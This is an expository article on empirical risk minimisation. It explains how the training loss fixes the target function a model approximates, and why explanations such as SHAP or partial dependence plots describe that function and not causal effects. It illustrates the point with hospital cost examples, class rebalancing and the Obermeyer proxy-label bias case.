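# What a model trained by empirical risk minimisation approximates, and how to judge explanations of it

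## Empirical risk minimisation and post-hoc explanation

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a general method for building a predictive model from data. An analyst gathers past cases with known outcomes, chooses how to score errors and which candidate functions to consider, and keeps the candidate with the smallest average error on those cases. Linear regression and most neural networks fit this description. Post-hoc explanation means describing such a model after training, for instance by scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction. People ask for explanations when a model is too complicated to read directly. The conclusions an explanation can support depend a good deal on the training objective, so the learning problem comes first.

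### The learning problem

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day of admission, what a patient's stay will cost. For each past patient, it has the final cost y and a record x of features, such as age, diagnosis, earlier admissions, and the number of blood tests doctors ordered on the first day. Let X and Y be the record and cost of a future patient. The theory assumes a joint probability distribution P over pairs (X, Y), which determines how often each combination occurs. Nobody knows P. The hospital has only n past pairs, which the theory treats as independent draws from P. Real hospital data violate this assumption, for example when one patient returns four times or prices rise every January, and the guarantees below weaken accordingly.

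Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes learning with three components: a generator of inputs, a "supervisor" that returns an outcome for each input, and a learning machine that can implement a set of functions. In the hospital, the supervisor is everything that happens between admission and the final bill. It is probabilistic because two patients with identical records can receive different bills.

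The analyst next picks a loss L(y, f(x)), a number for how bad it is to predict f(x) when the true cost is y. Squared error, (y − f(x))², is the usual choice for costs. The risk of a function f is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Since P is unknown, the hospital cannot compute R(f). It can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the n cases it has:

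R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Take three past stays that cost 4, 6 and 11 thousand euros, and a function that predicts 5, 6 and 8. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 9, so the empirical risk is 10/3, or about 3.3. A function that predicts 7 for everyone has squared errors of 9, 1 and 16 and an empirical risk of about 8.7. If these were the only two candidates, ERM would keep the one that scored 3.3. In practice the candidate class F is much larger: all linear functions of the record, say, or every function that a neural network of a given layout can compute under some setting of its weights. The ERM rule is then

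f̂ = the function f in F with the smallest R̂(f)

Vapnik points out that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of empirical risk minimisation. Actual training follows the rule loosely. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) lists as common departures finding only an approximate minimum, replacing the loss with a surrogate that is easier to optimise, and adding a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. Overfitting means fitting the sample so closely that predictions on new cases suffer. One reason to use a surrogate is that minimising the number of misclassified cases is typically computationally hard, as MIT's course notes *Classification Fundamentals* explain. The symbol f̂ stands for the function that training returned, whether or not it is an exact minimiser.

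### Why training error misleads

Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs proposed ERM for pattern classification in a 1961 dissertation. The theory of when it works came from Moscow, where Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together at the Institute of Control Sciences in autumn 1962, as Gammerman and Vovk recount in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (2015). One of their early problems concerned an analyst who picks, from N decision rules, one that classifies all l training cases correctly. How confident can the analyst be that the rule's true error rate is at most some small κ?

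If a rule fixed in advance has an error rate above κ, the probability that it makes no errors on l cases is at most (1 − κ)ˡ. This bound does not carry over to a rule that an algorithm chooses for its good record, because the search also finds rules whose records are good by luck. Many of Chervonenkis's colleagues, some of them very distinguished, thought that it did. He answered in 1965 that few people met at random in Moscow have syphilis, but the proportion is far higher in a venereal clinic, and searching for the best rule is like going to the clinic. For a search over N candidate rules, the corrected bound is N(1 − κ)ˡ. With κ at 5% and a 5% tolerance for being wrong, 59 cases without an error are enough for a rule fixed in advance, while the corrected bound requires 328 for a rule chosen from a million candidates.

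Counting the candidate functions does not help when F is infinite, as it is even for linear functions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had draft results for infinite classes by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968, and supplied the proofs later (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971). Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, traces the true beginnings of statistical learning theory to the 1968 note. The note extended the law of large numbers from estimating one probability to estimating infinitely many at once. For ERM, this means conditions under which the empirical risk comes close to the risk for every function in F simultaneously. Vapnik stresses that this uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for the risk of the function chosen by ERM to approach the lowest risk achievable in F as the sample grows.

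Most practitioners rely on a simpler method, a held-out test set of cases that play no part in training or choosing the model. If 1,000 rules guess by coin toss which of ten past patients stayed longer than a week, the chance that at least one rule gets all ten right is about 62%. That rule will still be wrong half the time on new patients, and its chance of another perfect score on ten of them is 1 in 1,024. The new cases give an unbiased estimate of its error rate because the rule does not depend on them. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that the standard results on how fast an average settles near its expected value do not hold when the analyst evaluates a model on its own training data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

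A held-out test set becomes less reliable as it is reused to choose between models. An analyst who compares forty models on one test set and reports the best score tends to underestimate the chosen model's risk, because the same score was used to select it. A fresh test set avoids this bias but still estimates only R(f̂), not the best achievable risk. A test risk of 3.3 is compatible with a best achievable risk of 3.2 or of 1.

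### Target function, learned function and explanation

The target function f* is the function with the smallest possible risk among all functions of the record, not only those in F. It depends on both the loss and the inputs. Under squared error, f*(x) is the average cost of patients whose record is x. If the hospital stops recording blood tests, f* changes even though the patients and their bills stay the same. Computing f* would require full knowledge of P, so it serves as a standard of comparison. The difference R(f̂) − R(f*) is the excess risk.

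The function f* is only a summary of the data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produces the records and the costs, including what causes what. For example, suppose every patient with record x costs 8,000 euros in one hospital, while in another half of them cost 4,000 and half cost 12,000. Under squared error, f*(x) is 8,000 euros in both hospitals.

Explanations are needed because f̂ is often a black box, a model whose outputs a person can observe but whose inner workings they cannot see or follow. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Portuguese school records. A linear model predicts a student's mathematics grade, on a scale of 0 to 20, as 10.46 plus 0.77 for each point by which the student's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. A reader can interpret the 0.77 as the strength of the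 association between the two grades. A three-layer neural network that uses all the available features cuts the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain presumably comes from the extra features and not from the network. But a single weight in the network corresponds to nothing about students, and it may push the prediction up, down or not at all, depending on all the other weights. A person can still study the network as a whole, as a map from inputs to outputs.

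A classifier normally computes a number before it returns a class. The decision function is the map from the input to that number. For example, a model that predicts whether a stay will exceed ten days may compute 0.37 and return "no" because 0.37 is below a cut-off of 0.5. A feature that raises the score from 0.37 to 0.45 affects the decision function's output but not the class, so a reader needs to know whether an explanation describes the score or the class.

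Write g for the explanation. Often g is itself a small model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the large one; *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines the problem of explaining a whole black box in this way, as finding an understandable model that can mimic it. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) writes the standard approach as a minimisation over a family G of interpretable models. In the present notation:

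g = the function in G with the smallest E[ L(f̂(X), g(X)) ]

This is the formula for risk with f̂(X) in place of the true outcome Y, so the actual cost no longer appears in it. In the toy example, the third patient's stay cost 11 thousand euros and the model predicted 8 thousand. An explanation that returns 8 thousand is perfectly faithful for that patient, while one that returns 11 thousand is wrong by 3 thousand as a description of the model, even though it matches the actual cost.

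*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) distinguishes the error of g against the black box f̂ over a chosen region of inputs from the complexity of g, counted for example in rules or tree depth. A very simple g can rarely match a complicated f̂ everywhere, so many methods require a good match only in a small region. The match also depends on the inputs used in the comparison. If the patients change, g may stop resembling f̂ even though f̂ has not changed.

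Other explanations are summaries and not imitations. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat all of them as statistics of functions. A mean condenses a dataset into one number; an explanation takes a function, perhaps together with a distribution and a single case, and condenses it into a short list of numbers. Whether g imitates or summarises, the order of dependence is the same:

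data-generating process → f* → f̂ → g

Training is meant to make the model f̂ approximate f*, and the explanation g describes f̂. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use a similar chain and call the explanation "a representation of a representation".

Five kinds of explanation account for much of the practice:

- A gradient is the rate at which the prediction for one case changes as each feature changes slightly.
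- LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the black box's outputs in the neighbourhood of one case.
- Shapley values, which the method SHAP computes, divide a prediction among the features by averaging how much the expected prediction moves when each feature's value becomes known, over all the orders in which the values could become known.
- A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction over all cases when the analyst sets one feature to each of its possible values in turn.
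- A counterfactual is the smallest change to a case that would give a different prediction.

Gradients, LIME and Shapley values are feature attributions, which assign a score to every feature. Bordt and colleagues are critical of attributions as a group. They argue that a counterfactual answers a question people actually have, what would need to change to get a different prediction, and that the answer clearly applies to one case only. Attribution methods are all supposed to answer "which features are important?", but they give very different answers for the same prediction, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea. That seems right, but it allows a milder conclusion. "Important" is ambiguous, and a particular attribution may still be a clear answer to some narrower question, provided its user can state the question.

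### Audit and inference

Freiesleben and colleagues trace many disputes over explanation methods to a confusion between two purposes, auditing and scientific inference. An auditor wants to know what the model does, is sceptical of it, and has something to check it against, such as a legal rule or known correct answers. A scientist wants to know what the world is like and uses the model to find out. The scientist has to trust the model because it is supposed to supply knowledge the scientist lacks.

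Auditing a model and using it for science call for different evidence. An auditor may well want to know what the hospital's model predicts for a two-year-old with forty earlier admissions, because a typing error could produce such a record. A scientist has little to learn from that prediction if no such patient exists. Auditing also comes first, because a scientist has no reason to trust the model until it has gone through several rounds of auditing and repair.

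The same plot can be useful for an audit but misleading for inference. Suppose that doctors order more first-day blood tests for sicker patients, that every patient gets at least one, and that each test costs 20 euros and has no effect on treatment. The record does not include severity of illness. Let the number of tests be the only feature, and let the average cost of a stay be 2,000 euros plus 1,500 for each test. Suppose also that training has gone perfectly, so f̂ equals f*. The partial dependence plot of predicted cost against number of tests is then a straight line that rises by 1,500 euros per test.

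The plot is right for an audit, because adding one test to a record does raise the prediction by 1,500 euros. An auditor might object to this if the hospital sets ward budgets from the predictions, because a ward could then raise its budget by ordering more tests.

A manager reads the same line as the effect of testing on cost and cancels one test per patient, expecting to save 1,500 euros a stay, but saves only 20. Better training could not have prevented this mistake, since the excess risk is zero, and neither could a more faithful explanation, since the plot reproduces f̂ exactly. The mistake is to treat f* as a description of the data-generating process. In that process, illness raises both the number of tests and the bill, and f* contains only the resulting association. The plot does support the weaker claim that patients with more tests cost more on average, by 1,500 euros per test,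 but only while doctors go on ordering tests as before. After the manager's cut, equally sick patients have one test fewer, so P has changed and the model's predictions are 1,480 euros too low on average.

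## Working out which function the training loss aims at

The hospital's model predicted average costs because the analyst had trained it with squared error. If the analyst had used absolute error, a perfectly trained model would have predicted median costs, and the manager's plot would have described those instead. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that if a question can't be answered from even the optimal predictor, it can't be answered from a trained approximation of it either. Working out the target is therefore useful before looking at any explanation, and the derivation takes only a few lines for the common losses.

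### From a loss to its target

The risk is an average, over records, of the expected loss at each record. Since f* may be any function at all, its value at one record puts no constraint on its value at another, and the risk is smallest when the expected loss is smallest at every record separately. At each x, the task is to choose the single prediction a that minimises

E[ L(Y, a) | X = x ]

which is the average loss among patients with record x.

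Take squared error first. Write m for the mean outcome at x, and suppose that outcomes have finite variance. Adding and subtracting m inside the square gives

E[(Y − a)² | x] = E[(Y − m)² | x] + 2(m − a)·E[Y − m | x] + (m − a)²

The middle term is zero, because outcomes deviate from their own mean by zero on average. The term before it is the variance of the outcome at x, which does not depend on a. That leaves (m − a)², which is smallest when a = m. Hence f*(x) = E[Y | X = x], the conditional mean. Kakade, in *Introduction and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, averages the same identity over all records:

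R(f) = E[ Var(Y | X) ] + E[ (f(X) − f*(X))² ]

The variance term is R(f*), the error that no function of this record can remove, and the other term is the excess risk. When the outcome is either 0 or 1, its mean is the probability of a 1, so the function that minimises squared error gives that probability.

With absolute error, raising the prediction by one cent adds a cent of error for every patient whose cost is at or below the prediction and removes a cent for every patient whose cost is above it. Raising it helps as long as more than half of the patients have costs above it, so the best prediction is the median.

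Quantile loss weights underprediction and overprediction differently. Each euro of error adds τ to the loss when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. Raising the prediction a slightly therefore adds (1 − τ)·P(Y ≤ a) per euro to the expected loss and removes τ·P(Y > a). These effects cancel when P(Y ≤ a) = τ. With τ = 0.85, the target is the cost that 85% of such patients do not exceed.

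The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The expected loss of predicting class k is therefore 1 − P(Y = k | x), which is smallest for the most probable class.

Log loss applies to models that return a probability qₖ for every class. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. If the true probabilities are pₖ, the expected loss is

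−Σ pₖ log qₖ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The model can change only the last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when every qₖ equals pₖ. So the target of log loss is the whole list of conditional probabilities. Language models are also trained on this loss, with one class for each possible next token.

### Two perfect models and one feature

Suppose that, for patients with a given record, the cost in the year after discharge is €0, €1,000 or €10,000, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.2 × €1,000 + 0.1 × €10,000 = €1,200, and the median is €0. If a feature such as living alone changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean rises to €2,200 but the median stays at €0, because more than half of the patients still cost nothing.

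| Loss | Loss for outcome y and prediction a | Target f*(x) | Without → with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (y − a)² | Conditional mean | 12 → 22 |
| Absolute error | Absolute value of y − a | Conditional median | 0 → 0 |
| Quantile loss, τ = 0.85 | τ(y − a) if y ≥ a, otherwise (1 − τ)(a − y) | Conditional τ-quantile | 10 → 100 |
| 0-1 loss | 1 if a ≠ y, otherwise 0 | Most probable class | 0 → 0 |
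| Log loss | Minus the log of the probability given to y | All conditional probabilities | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) → (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |

The analyst who trains with squared error should report that living alone adds 1,000 euros to the prediction, while the one who trains with absolute error should report that it adds nothing. Both models are perfect and both explanations are faithful, but a reader would think the feature important after the first report and irrelevant after the second. The disagreement goes away once each analyst states whether the model predicts the mean or the median cost. Living alone doubles the chance of a very expensive year, which matters for a budget but doesn't change the typical patient's cost.

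People often don't say which quantity a prediction should estimate. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and predicted the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and its absolute percentage error was lower by a factor of about eighteen. The statistician scored worse because these measures reward predicting something other than the mean.

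Absolute percentage error was the most used measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, but its target is hard to describe. It is the median of a distribution in which each outcome's probability has been divided by the outcome, so small outcomes count for more. If a stay costs 1, 2 or 10 thousand euros with equal probability, the mean is 4.3 thousand and the median 2 thousand, but the best prediction under absolute percentage error is 1 thousand. Transforming the outcome also changes the target. Many analysts train with squared error on the logarithm of cost and then convert the prediction back. For a cost that is equally likely to be 1 or 100, this gives 10, while the mean is 50.5.

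### What a classifier's score means

Most classifiers compute a score s and predict the positive class when s is above zero. They are trained to minimise a surrogate loss of that score instead of 0-1 loss. Suppose the classes are coded as +1 and −1, and p is the probability of +1 at a given record. The surrogate determines what we can infer about p from a perfectly trained score.

Logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). Its expected value at the record is

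p·log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + e^s)

and setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives e^s = p/(1 − p). The target score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it back into a probability. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call a loss "proper" if the true probability minimises its expected value, and treat logistic loss as a proper loss combined with a link function that converts between probabilities and scores.

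A reader of attributions has to know whether they are on the link scale (such as log-odds) or the response scale (such as probability). An attribution of +1 in log-odds raises a probability from 1% to 2.7%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. SHAP's explainer for tree models uses log-odds by default for XGBoost classifiers, so a chart of its values shows changes in probability only if the user has requested them.

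Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), is the surrogate behind support vector machines. For scores between −1 and 1 its expected value is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p)s

Between s = −1 and s = +1, the expected hinge loss is a straight line in s, so its minimum is at +1 if p is above one half and at −1 if p is below. Scores outside the interval do no better. A perfect hinge-loss model therefore gives the same score to a patient with p = 0.51 and a patient with p = 0.99. An explanation of that model should give zero attribution to a feature that moves patients from 0.51 to 0.99, and the maximum to one that moves them from 0.49 to 0.51.

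In practice, support vector machines return graded scores such as 0.2 and 0.9. These gradations come from the restricted function class, the penalty on complexity and the finite sample. They may well track the probability to some extent, but the target gives no reason to rely on that. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, show that in the limit of unlimited data, probabilities cannot be recovered from the hinge score in any interval. Squaring the hinge loss makes them recoverable over the whole range from 0 to 1, while a mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds ordinary hinge makes them recoverable only between 1/4 and 3/4. The advantage of ordinary hinge loss is that the fitted function depends on only some of the training cases, which makes it faster to evaluate. Bartlett and Tewari prove that this sparseness disappears over any range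 in which the probabilities are recoverable.

Logistic and hinge loss are both classification-calibrated surrogates, which means that the best score under each always has the sign of the more probable class. Bartlett and Tewari's test for calibration of a convex loss of the product ys is whether its slope at zero is negative. Driving the risk of a calibrated surrogate towards its minimum also drives the error rate towards its minimum. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) describes this as a small surrogate risk implying a small risk under the original loss. The guarantee covers the predicted class but not whether the size of the score has a meaning.

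Analysts also choose between models by AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) shows that the conditional probability maximises AUC. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, any increasing function of that probability, such as its cube, also maximises it. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that a case scored 0.3 has a 30% chance of being positive.

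### Class weights and resampling

When the outcome is rare, a model can reach high accuracy by always predicting that it will not happen. Many analysts respond by giving the rare class a weight w in the loss. Under log loss, the expected loss at a record becomes

−w·p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

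With p = 0.1 and w = 9, the target is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5, so a perfectly trained model would predict a 50% risk for patients among whom one in ten has the outcome. Squared error leads to the same formula. Gneiting proved more generally that weighting squared error by w(Y) moves the target from the mean to E[Y·w(Y)] / E[w(Y)].

The weight multiplies every patient's odds by w, which adds log w to every log-odds score and leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Attributions in log-odds also stay the same, apart from the baseline, as long as the model matches its target. Attributions in probability change unevenly. Suppose one feature raises a patient's risk from 0.1 to 0.2 and another raises a different patient's risk from 0.5 to 0.7. With w = 9, the model's output rises from 0.50 to 0.69 for the first patient and from 0.90 to 0.95 for the second. The first feature, which has the smaller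 effect on risk, now appears to have more than three times the effect of the second.

Including each positive case nine times in the dataset has the same effect as giving it a weight of nine. Discarding eight of every nine negative cases at random has the same effect in expectation. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates new positive cases by interpolating between existing ones, so the formula holds only roughly. Balancing a dataset to equal class sizes can imply a very large weight. If 3.2% of patients have the outcome, the weight is about 30, and a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a target of 77%.

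Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested class rebalancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They invited researchers who had published risk models to retrain them, changing only the class balance, to 1:1. If the models came close to their targets, they should rank patients almost as before but give wrong probabilities, and this is more or less what happened. The AUC changed by −0.002 with copied positives, −0.004 with discarded negatives and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

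An analyst who knows w can in principle undo the shift with p = q/(q + w(1 − q)), but this may not be enough in practice. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the miscalibration, perhaps because resampling also changes how well the model learns. Moving the decision cut-off is usually simpler. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to act whenever 9p exceeds 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 0.1. An unweighted model with its cut-off moved from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the same decisions without shifting the probabilities. Few users would learn of the problem from research on SMOTE. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

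### Inputs, sample and label

The target f* depends on which features are recorded as well as on the loss. If the analyst removes a feature, the new f* at a shortened record is the average of the old f* over the patients who share that record. The new f* then uses the remaining features to predict some of what the removed one predicted. In the blood-test example, recording severity of illness would cut the rise in f* from 1,500 euros per test to 20, if severity accounted for the rest of the difference. An attribution to a feature therefore depends on which other features were in the record.

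The way the sample is selected can also change the target f* if the outcome itself affects who gets into the data. Leaving out patients over 80 does not change f* for a 60-year-old, although the training data then contain nothing about 85-year-olds. But suppose that, for the patients whose costs are 0, 10 or 100, half of the most expensive bills are still open when the analyst extracts the records, and so are missing from the data. This acts like a weight of 0.5 on those outcomes, and by Gneiting's formula the target drops from 12 to (2 + 5)/0.95, or about 7.4. A test set drawn from the same extract has the same gap, so the test score does not reveal the error. Banks face a harder version of this problem, because they see repayment only for the applicants to whom they lent money.

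The label is the column of data used as Y. It is often a proxy, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of one that nobody has measured. The best-known case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The hospital they studied wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' future healthcare costs. It made these predictions from insurance claims, without using race.

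The score predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. When Obermeyer's group trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%.

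As with the blood tests, neither better training nor a more faithful explanation would have revealed the fault. If having few clinic visits lowered a person's score, an attribution would correctly show this, and a doctor who thought the score measured sickness might conclude that people who rarely see a doctor are healthy.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the result on a national dataset of 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84% in their tests. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told it to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. Obermeyer and colleagues' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises organisations to write down, for each algorithm, the ideal target next to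 the variable it predicts. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through such tools. From May 2025 the rule required healthcare organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar traits, although the fault in this case lay in the label.

### Questions for the documentation

Before reading an explanation, it helps to look for answers to these questions in the model's documentation or, failing that, in its training code.

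- Which loss did training minimise, and did anyone transform the outcome first? A reported accuracy or AUC does not answer this, because analysts often evaluate a model with a different measure from the one they trained it on. For a cost model, an average prediction far below the average cost suggests that the target is not the mean.
- What number does the explanation describe: a predicted class, a probability, log-odds, or a score with no fixed scale?
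- Did the analyst weight or resample the classes, and did anyone correct the probabilities afterwards? The settings to look for include `class_weight` in scikit-learn and `scale_pos_weight` in XGBoost. If there is no record, compare the average predicted probability with the observed rate on new cases. An average prediction of 30% for an event that happens to 3% of patients is a strong hint.
- Which features did the model receive, and when did each value enter the record? A diagnosis code that staff add at discharge will not be there on the day of admission. It is also worth asking which obvious features are absent, since others may be standing in for them.
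- How did cases get into the training data, and could the outcome have influenced whether they did?
- What exactly does the label record, and who produced it? Where it is a proxy, the explanation should carry the proxy's own name. A plot of the score that Obermeyer's group studied needs an axis marked "predicted spending".

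## Measuring how close the learned function comes to its target

If f̂ and f* were identical, a faithful explanation of f̂ would also correctly describe f*. In practice they differ, and the usual measure is the excess risk, R(f̂) − R(f*). Learning theory explains where the excess comes from and how more data reduce it, but rarely gives a useful estimate of its size for a particular network. Even a known and very small excess risk puts almost no constraint on some properties of f̂, including the slopes used in gradient explanations.

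### Three sources of excess risk

Let f_F be the function in the candidate class F with the smallest risk, and f_n the function in F with the smallest empirical risk. Training returns f̂, which need not be f_n because an optimiser may stop early. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess risk accordingly:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

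The brackets contain the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error, in that order. Approximation error is the extra risk that results from restricting the search to F. A larger class reduces it, but more data do not. Estimation error arises because the analyst minimises an average over n cases instead of the risk. More data reduce it, and a larger class usually increases it. Longer or more careful optimisation reduces the optimisation error but takes more computing time. The optimisation error can be negative, because stopping early sometimes gives a function with lower risk than the exact minimiser of the average.

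For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1, let f*(x) = x², and let the outcome be f*(X) plus noise of variance 1. The best straight line is x − 1/6, with an approximation error of 1/180, or about 0.0056. Fitting p coefficients by least squares to n cases adds an estimation error of roughly p/n. With 100 cases, the line has an expected excess risk of about 0.0056 + 0.02 = 0.026, while a parabola has about 0.03. The line is therefore the better choice for prediction, even though f* is curved, and the parabola becomes better only above about 180 cases. But the fitted line's slope is about 1 everywhere, while the slope of f* rises from 0 to 2.

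Bottou and Bousquet recommend running the optimiser until its error is negligible when data are scarce. If computing time is scarce instead, it can be better to optimise roughly and process more cases. They analysed several algorithms for models that are linear in their parameters. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one random case at a time, was among the worst at minimising the empirical risk but among the best at reaching a low risk in limited time.

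### Bounding the estimation error

Nobody can compute the estimation error directly, because it is a difference between two unknown risks. It is possible to bound it. Let Δ be the largest gap between risk and empirical risk, |R(f) − R̂(f)|, over all functions in F. Adding and subtracting empirical risks gives

R(f_n) − R(f_F) = [R(f_n) − R̂(f_n)] + [R̂(f_n) − R̂(f_F)] + [R̂(f_F) − R(f_F)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no function in F has a smaller empirical risk than f_n. Each outer bracket is at most Δ, so the estimation error is at most 2Δ. If the optimiser stops within ρ of the smallest empirical risk, the same steps show that the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors is at most 2Δ + ρ.

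It remains to find how large Δ can be. The bound that Chervonenkis's colleagues needed, N(1 − κ)ˡ, covers only rules that make no errors on the training cases. For rules that do make errors, Rossi (2021), in *Empirical Risk Minimization*, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then for one function fixed in advance the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With N candidates, the probability that any of them has such a gap is at most N times as large. Setting 2N·e^(−2nε²) equal to a tolerance δ and solving for ε gives

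ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(2N/δ) is ln(40,000,000), or about 17.5. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.030. So with 95% confidence, every candidate's empirical risk is within about 0.030 of its risk, and the risk of the candidate that ERM chooses is at most about 0.059 above the lowest risk among the million.

Because of the logarithm, the gap grows slowly with the number of candidates. It would be 0.014 for a single function fixed in advance and 0.040 for a trillion candidates. Halving the gap, however, takes four times as many examples. The guarantee also compares f_n only with the best function in F, so if all million candidates are poor, the excess risk over f* can be much larger than 0.059.

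### Why such bounds are loose for deep networks

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives a gap of about 15, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls a bound vacuous when its upper limit exceeds the largest possible value of the loss. Infinite classes need a different measure of size, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. This measure does not make the bound useful for networks, because *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the resulting bounds grow at least as fast as the number of parameters.

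Even with a more careful count, Δ depends on the worst function in F. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that image networks can fit random labels. If F is that large, it may well contain a network that has memorised the training set and does no better than chance on everything else. With ten equally common labels, that network has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 0.9, so Δ would be at least 0.9 however good f̂ is.

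Reviewers disagree on how general this obstacle is. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, write that Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any uniform bound over a fixed set of networks must be vacuous. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same work more cautiously, as an argument that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning. That wording seems safer because the proofs concern particular learning problems.

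Recent work therefore aims to stop functions that training would never return from loosening the bound. The bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey cover only the region of parameter space that the optimiser visits. Other bounds penalise each function according to the length of its description. If L bits are enough to specify f̂ in a code fixed before seeing the data, then L·ln 2 replaces the logarithm of the number of candidates. A compressible network gets a good bound even if F also contains networks that memorise. But the compression has to be severe. With 50,000 examples, this simple version guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the description is no longer than about 1,400 bits.

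Refinements have made the approach usable. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a bound showing, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. For language models, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case in which the expected loss is at most 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.) Uniform guessing among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so the bound is informative, but it still allows the expected loss to be nearly twice the training loss. The gap that researchers observe is far smaller.

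*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) obtained tighter bounds by describing a model's training instead of its weights. A student model proposes samples, a stronger teacher model selects which ones the student trains on, and the code records only the selections. At equal loss, larger models needed shorter codes, and the bounds improved with scale up to billions of parameters. The guarantee applies to the student, so certifying an existing model requires training a student to imitate it.

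These bounds limit the difference between training loss and risk. They do not contain R(f*), so even a bound of zero would leave the excess risk unknown. Theorems about the whole excess risk need stronger assumptions. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many that assume the optimisation error is zero, and a few that include it for networks with a special parallel structure and a modified form of gradient descent. The theorems also assume that f* is smooth. Under squared error, the excess risk then shrinks roughly as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where d is the number of features and β is, loosely, the number of derivatives f* has. With β = 2 and 20 features, the exponent is −1/6, so a tenfold reduction requires a million times as many cases. Networks can do better when f* has a simpler structure, but an analyst who does not know f* cannot easily check whether it does.

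### What a small excess risk guarantees

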